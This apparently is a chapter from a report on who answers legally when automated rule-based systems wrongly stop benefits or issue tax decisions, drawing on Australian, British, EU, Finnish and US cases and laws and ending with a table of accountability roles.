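An auditor's findings change little unless somebody has to explain the fault and can face consequences for it. When software stops a payment, lawyers may argue about whether anyone made a decision, and policy staff, programmers and contractors can each say somebody else is responsible.

### Was there a decision?

In 2014 an Australian taxpayer named Pintarich owed A$1,156,788, including about A$335,000 in interest for paying late. His accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. A tax officer discussed the debt with both men, then typed some details into a template, and a computer system produced and posted a letter that the officer had not read. In the letter, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of A$839,115 by 30 January 2015, "inclusive of" estimated interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and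 paid on time.

The tax office later told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed most of the interest. He argued that the office had already decided to cancel it and could not decide again. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges agreed with him about the natural meaning of the letter but ruled against him. They held that a decision to cancel interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest, and wrongly thought he lacked the authority to cancel so much.

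The third judge, Justice Kerr, would have asked whether the officer was doing his normal job and whether people outside the agency would take the result for a decision. He saw no difference between this letter and a dictated letter that a typist gets wrong and the official signs without checking. If an agency could disown such a letter, nobody could safely rely on one, including the bank that had lent Pintarich the money. The majority expected cases like this to be rare, but Kerr doubted it because agencies increasingly use software to decide things without human thought. In October 2018, the High Court refused to hear a further appeal (The Tax Institute, 2018).

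Kerr's approach suits automated agencies better. Taken literally, the majority's test would mean that a fully automatic grant of a benefit is not a decision, so the claimant could not hold the agency to it. No one reached a conclusion about the woman in hospital either. That might mean that the agency never lawfully stopped her benefit, but it might also mean that a tribunal limited to reviewing decisions has nothing to review. The majority left room to avoid these results by accepting that their test might not fit every issue.

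Kerr's approach would not stop agencies from correcting their mistakes either. Australian law sometimes lets an agency treat a seriously flawed decision as void and make it again. The tax office chose not to make that argument in this case.

### Laws that supply a decision-maker

A legislature can settle who answers for a program's output by treating it as somebody's decision, which lawyers call deeming. HWL Ebsworth's *Automated decision making and administrative law* (2021), a law firm's presentation, describes the Australian provision for social security. The departmental secretary may arrange for computer programs under the secretary's control to make any decision the secretary could make under social security law. The law then treats the program's decision as the secretary's.

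Under this provision, the woman in hospital would have a decision to appeal against and an office-holder who had to defend it. But the secretary has never heard of her, and deeming the decision to be the secretary's doesn't create reasons that nobody had or make the decision lawful. The automatic penalties for unemployed Australians were legally the secretary's decisions, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman still found them unlawful because nobody had used the discretion that parliament had created. According to the Ombudsman's guidance, the courts haven't settled whether software can ever exercise a discretion on the secretary's behalf, and agencies should get independent legal advice before they try.

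Britain had a similar dispute over tax. A person has to file a tax return only if "an officer" gives them notice, but HMRC's computers had been sending these notices for years. Taxpayers facing penalties for late returns began to demand proof that an officer had been involved. In 2019 a tribunal held that HMRC had to prove an officer had authorised the notice, though the notice need not name the officer.

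Peter Marano used this argument against penalties of more than £574,000 for a late return. Computer records were almost the only evidence HMRC had that the notice and penalties had gone out. The first tribunal inferred that HMRC's staff must have programmed the system, since there was no sign that anyone had hacked it or that it had programmed itself. The Upper Tribunal called this speculation, because HMRC had outsourced some of this work in another case and nobody had shown whose computers produced these records. On that basis, Marano would have won.

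He lost because Parliament had changed the law in the meantime. Section 103 of the *Finance Act 2020* lets HMRC do anything a tax officer can do, "whether by means involving the use of a computer or otherwise". It applies as if it had always been in force, except where a taxpayer had already won on this point before 11 March 2020. In *Peter Marano v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2024), the Court of Appeal confirmed that HMRC no longer has to prove an officer's involvement.

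HMRC's *Income tax automation challenges* defends the change on cost grounds and says it created no new obligations. The minister responsible, Jesse Norman (2020), told a parliamentary committee that the change only clarified the law. This is mostly reasonable for a notice to file a return, because sending one takes little judgement and finding the officer behind a notice from 2013 would not have helped Marano understand it.

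But the section covers "anything" an officer can do under tax law, including decisions that take far more judgement. It also removed one of HMRC's reasons to keep a record of who set up a system and chose its criteria. The Court of Appeal said the section was not intended to authorise artificial intelligence, but did not decide whether the section would allow a process with no human involvement. British benefits law is stricter, because it lets a computer make a decision only if an officer is responsible for its operation.

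### Many hands

Deeming identifies whom to sue, but that may not be the person who could have prevented the mistake. Dennis Thompson, an American political theorist, called this difficulty "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many people contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is responsible. Thompson rejects always blaming whoever is at the top, because that person may have had no part in the mistake. He also rejects blaming only the organisation, because then no individual has to answer.

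He would instead judge each official individually. An official is responsible if something he did or failed to do contributed to the result, unless he acted under compulsion or in ignorance that he could not reasonably have avoided. He is not excused by the fact that somebody else would have done the same. By this test, DEWR's policy staff and its lawyers were both responsible for the unlawful Australian penalties, since either group could have discovered the mistake by asking the other.

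In practice, the blame may fall on the human operator of an automated system, even if she had little control over what happened. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studied accidents involving automated systems, calls that person a "moral crumple zone" in her 2019 paper of that name. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the operator may absorb the blame and so protect the technology and its makers. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

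In a benefits office, the official who approves the software's proposal is likely to be blamed for failures they had little control over. The temporary staff who suspended child benefit for HMRC, for example, had not chosen to rely on flight records or to delay the payroll check. Claimants can be blamed in the same way. Indiana's process treated their mistakes as a refusal to cooperate, and Michigan's software treated their failure to reply as fraud.

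### When a contractor runs the system

Outsourcing involves more parties in these decisions. KFF Health News found that at least 25 American states have hired the consulting firm Deloitte to build or run the systems that control access to Medicaid and other benefits. In Michigan, Deloitte's contracts since 2006 are worth roughly $768 million and make it responsible for developing, maintaining and operating the state's system. KFF Health News found that this system had wrongly refused disabled people Medicaid or given them more limited cover.

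Deloitte and Michigan's health department both deny any widespread problem. Deloitte also says the states own these systems and set their specifications.

Even if he is right about ownership, Deloitte could still be responsible for an error. The state is at fault if the specification leaves out a group of disabled people, and the firm is at fault if the code departs from a correct specification. Somebody has to compare the code with the specification to tell which happened, but the lawyer for the disabled woman who was refused Medicaid in Michigan could not get a meeting with state officials to find out what had gone wrong.

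The state may also depend on the contractor to explain the system. In 2010 Michigan's auditors found that the contractor had not passed on the knowledge the state needed to run the system independently. The state says it now can. In its bid documents, Deloitte offered its understanding of the system as a reason to hire it again, which also suggests how hard the firm would be to replace.

Deloitte also had a contract, worth $1.12 billion over a decade, for the system at issue in the 2024 ruling against Tennessee's Medicaid programme, but the claimants did not sue the firm. It makes sense for claimants to sue the state, because they shouldn't have to work out who made the mistake. But a firm that bears none of the cost has less reason to prevent the next one. A state could require its contractor to hand over the specification, code and test results, to answer auditors' questions directly, and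 to pay for the harm when its code departs from the specification.

### Consequences for officials

Senior officials received some of the blame for Robodebt. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission announced that 12 current and former officials, including two former heads of department, had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times in total. The code provided no penalty for those who had already left. The others received reprimands, fines or demotions. The National Anti-Corruption Commission decided in June 2024 not to investigate six people whom the royal commission had referred to it. It reversed that decision in February 2025, more than five years after the scheme ended.

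These delays weaken the deterrent, because an official who approves a doubtful scheme may expect to retire before anyone investigates it. The compensation, meanwhile, came from public funds.

Finland tries to settle responsibility before a system is deployed. Under its constitution, anyone who suffers a loss or a violation of their rights through an official's unlawful act or omission can demand a criminal trial and damages. Heikkonen, Koivisto and Koulu, in a 2024 report for the Nordic Council of Ministers, link this right to the ban on letting learned models decide cases. If people wrote the rules, officials can know how the system works, and investigators can use its documentation to find whoever was responsible for a fault. The decision to deploy a system must therefore state who is responsible for each part.

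The weakness of Finnish official liability is that it applies only to individuals, not to officials jointly or to the administration as a whole. If a lawyer and a programmer each do sensible work on different assumptions, as people did in Australia, it may be impossible to show that either was at fault. Lawmakers also dropped some of the powers they had planned for the board that supervises these systems, and the board has very limited power to issue binding orders.

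Individual liability could also leave the person who signs the deployment decision taking the blame for failures he had little control over. It would be better for the agency to compensate the claimant without requiring her to show who was at fault, and for each official to answer for his own part of the work.

### Which laws cover a rule engine?

Most automated decisions on benefits and tax come from rule engines, so a law that applies only to artificial intelligence can miss them. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does cover them, giving people a right not to be subject to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects if it is based solely on automated processing. But EU or national law may authorise such decisions if it includes suitable safeguards, so for public agencies the article mainly requires safeguards rather than banning automated decisions.

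How strong these safeguards must be is disputed. In some Finnish tax cases, people can give their views before being charged a late fee of less than €200 only if special circumstances require it. Heikkonen and her colleagues question whether this satisfies EU law.

In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU Court of Justice considered who makes an automated decision. SCHUFA calculated how likely people were to repay a loan, and banks used its scores to decide whether to lend. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew "strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a benefits agency probably can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an official approve whatever the software or a contractor proposes.

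Britain has since relaxed its version of this rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most fully automated decisions and keeps tighter restrictions mainly for those that use sensitive information, such as health data. An agency must tell people about the decision, let them comment on and contest it, and provide human intervention. A decision counts as fully automated if it involves no "meaningful" human involvement, and it is worth asking whether HMRC's child benefit suspensions had any. These rules also apply to rule engines. New Zealand widened the use of automation in its 2025 law on yearly benefit reviews.

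The EU's AI Act covers only some automated decisions by public authorities. Its high-risk rules, which the EU has postponed to December 2027, will apply to AI that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The rules require risk management, logs and human oversight, and public bodies must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. They do not cover tax assessment or most licences. The Act also leaves out rule engines, so it would not have covered Robodebt's averaging, which required only division.

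American federal policy has the same gap. A White House memorandum of April 2025 requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it, and give people a way to appeal. It excludes systems whose behaviour depends only on rules defined by people, so it probably doesn't cover the VA software that grants death benefits, except for any trained model that reads the death certificates. The memorandum also doesn't bind the states, which run Medicaid.

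Australia is still planning the government-wide framework for automated decisions that the Robodebt royal commission recommended. DEWR's secretary put off the Digital Protections Framework to keep it consistent with that wider plan, although there was already a duty to make it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman thought it would have been better to make the Digital Protections Framework then and revise it later, since people were facing penalties in the meantime.

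A narrower Australian duty begins in December 2026, when agencies must disclose in their privacy policies how they use computer programs in decisions that could significantly affect people. The term "computer program" includes rule engines. Other legislatures could copy that wording, because someone who loses her income needs the same protection whether the software learned its rules or a programmer wrote them.

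### Dividing the work

Before launch, the agency should decide who answers for what internally, because these laws don't assign responsibility within it. It should name a person for each role in the table, even if one person fills several. The head of the agency still answers to the claimant for the whole decision. Blame should depend on what each person could control, which matters most for the reviewer.

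| Role | What they must explain | To whom | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy owner | What the rule is for, and which wrong results the agency has accepted | The minister and parliament | Parliament changes the rule or withdraws the power to automate it; discipline for ignoring warnings |
| Legal reader | How they interpreted unclear words, and where the law requires discretion | The policy owner, and a court if someone challenges the reading | A court rejects the reading and the agency reopens the decisions that relied on it |
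| Coder | How the code follows the approved reading, and what the tests found | The legal reader and the auditor | Staff correct the code; a contractor also pays for harm from departures |
| Data owner | What each record proves, what it leaves out and how often it is wrong | The auditor and the data protection authority | The authority restricts use of the data |
| Reviewer | What they read, and why they accepted or changed the proposal | The claimant and the tribunal | The tribunal overturns the decision; discipline only if the reviewer had the time, information and power to decide differently |
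| Auditor | How they chose cases, and what they did not check | Parliament and the public | Parliament orders a new audit or appoints someone else |
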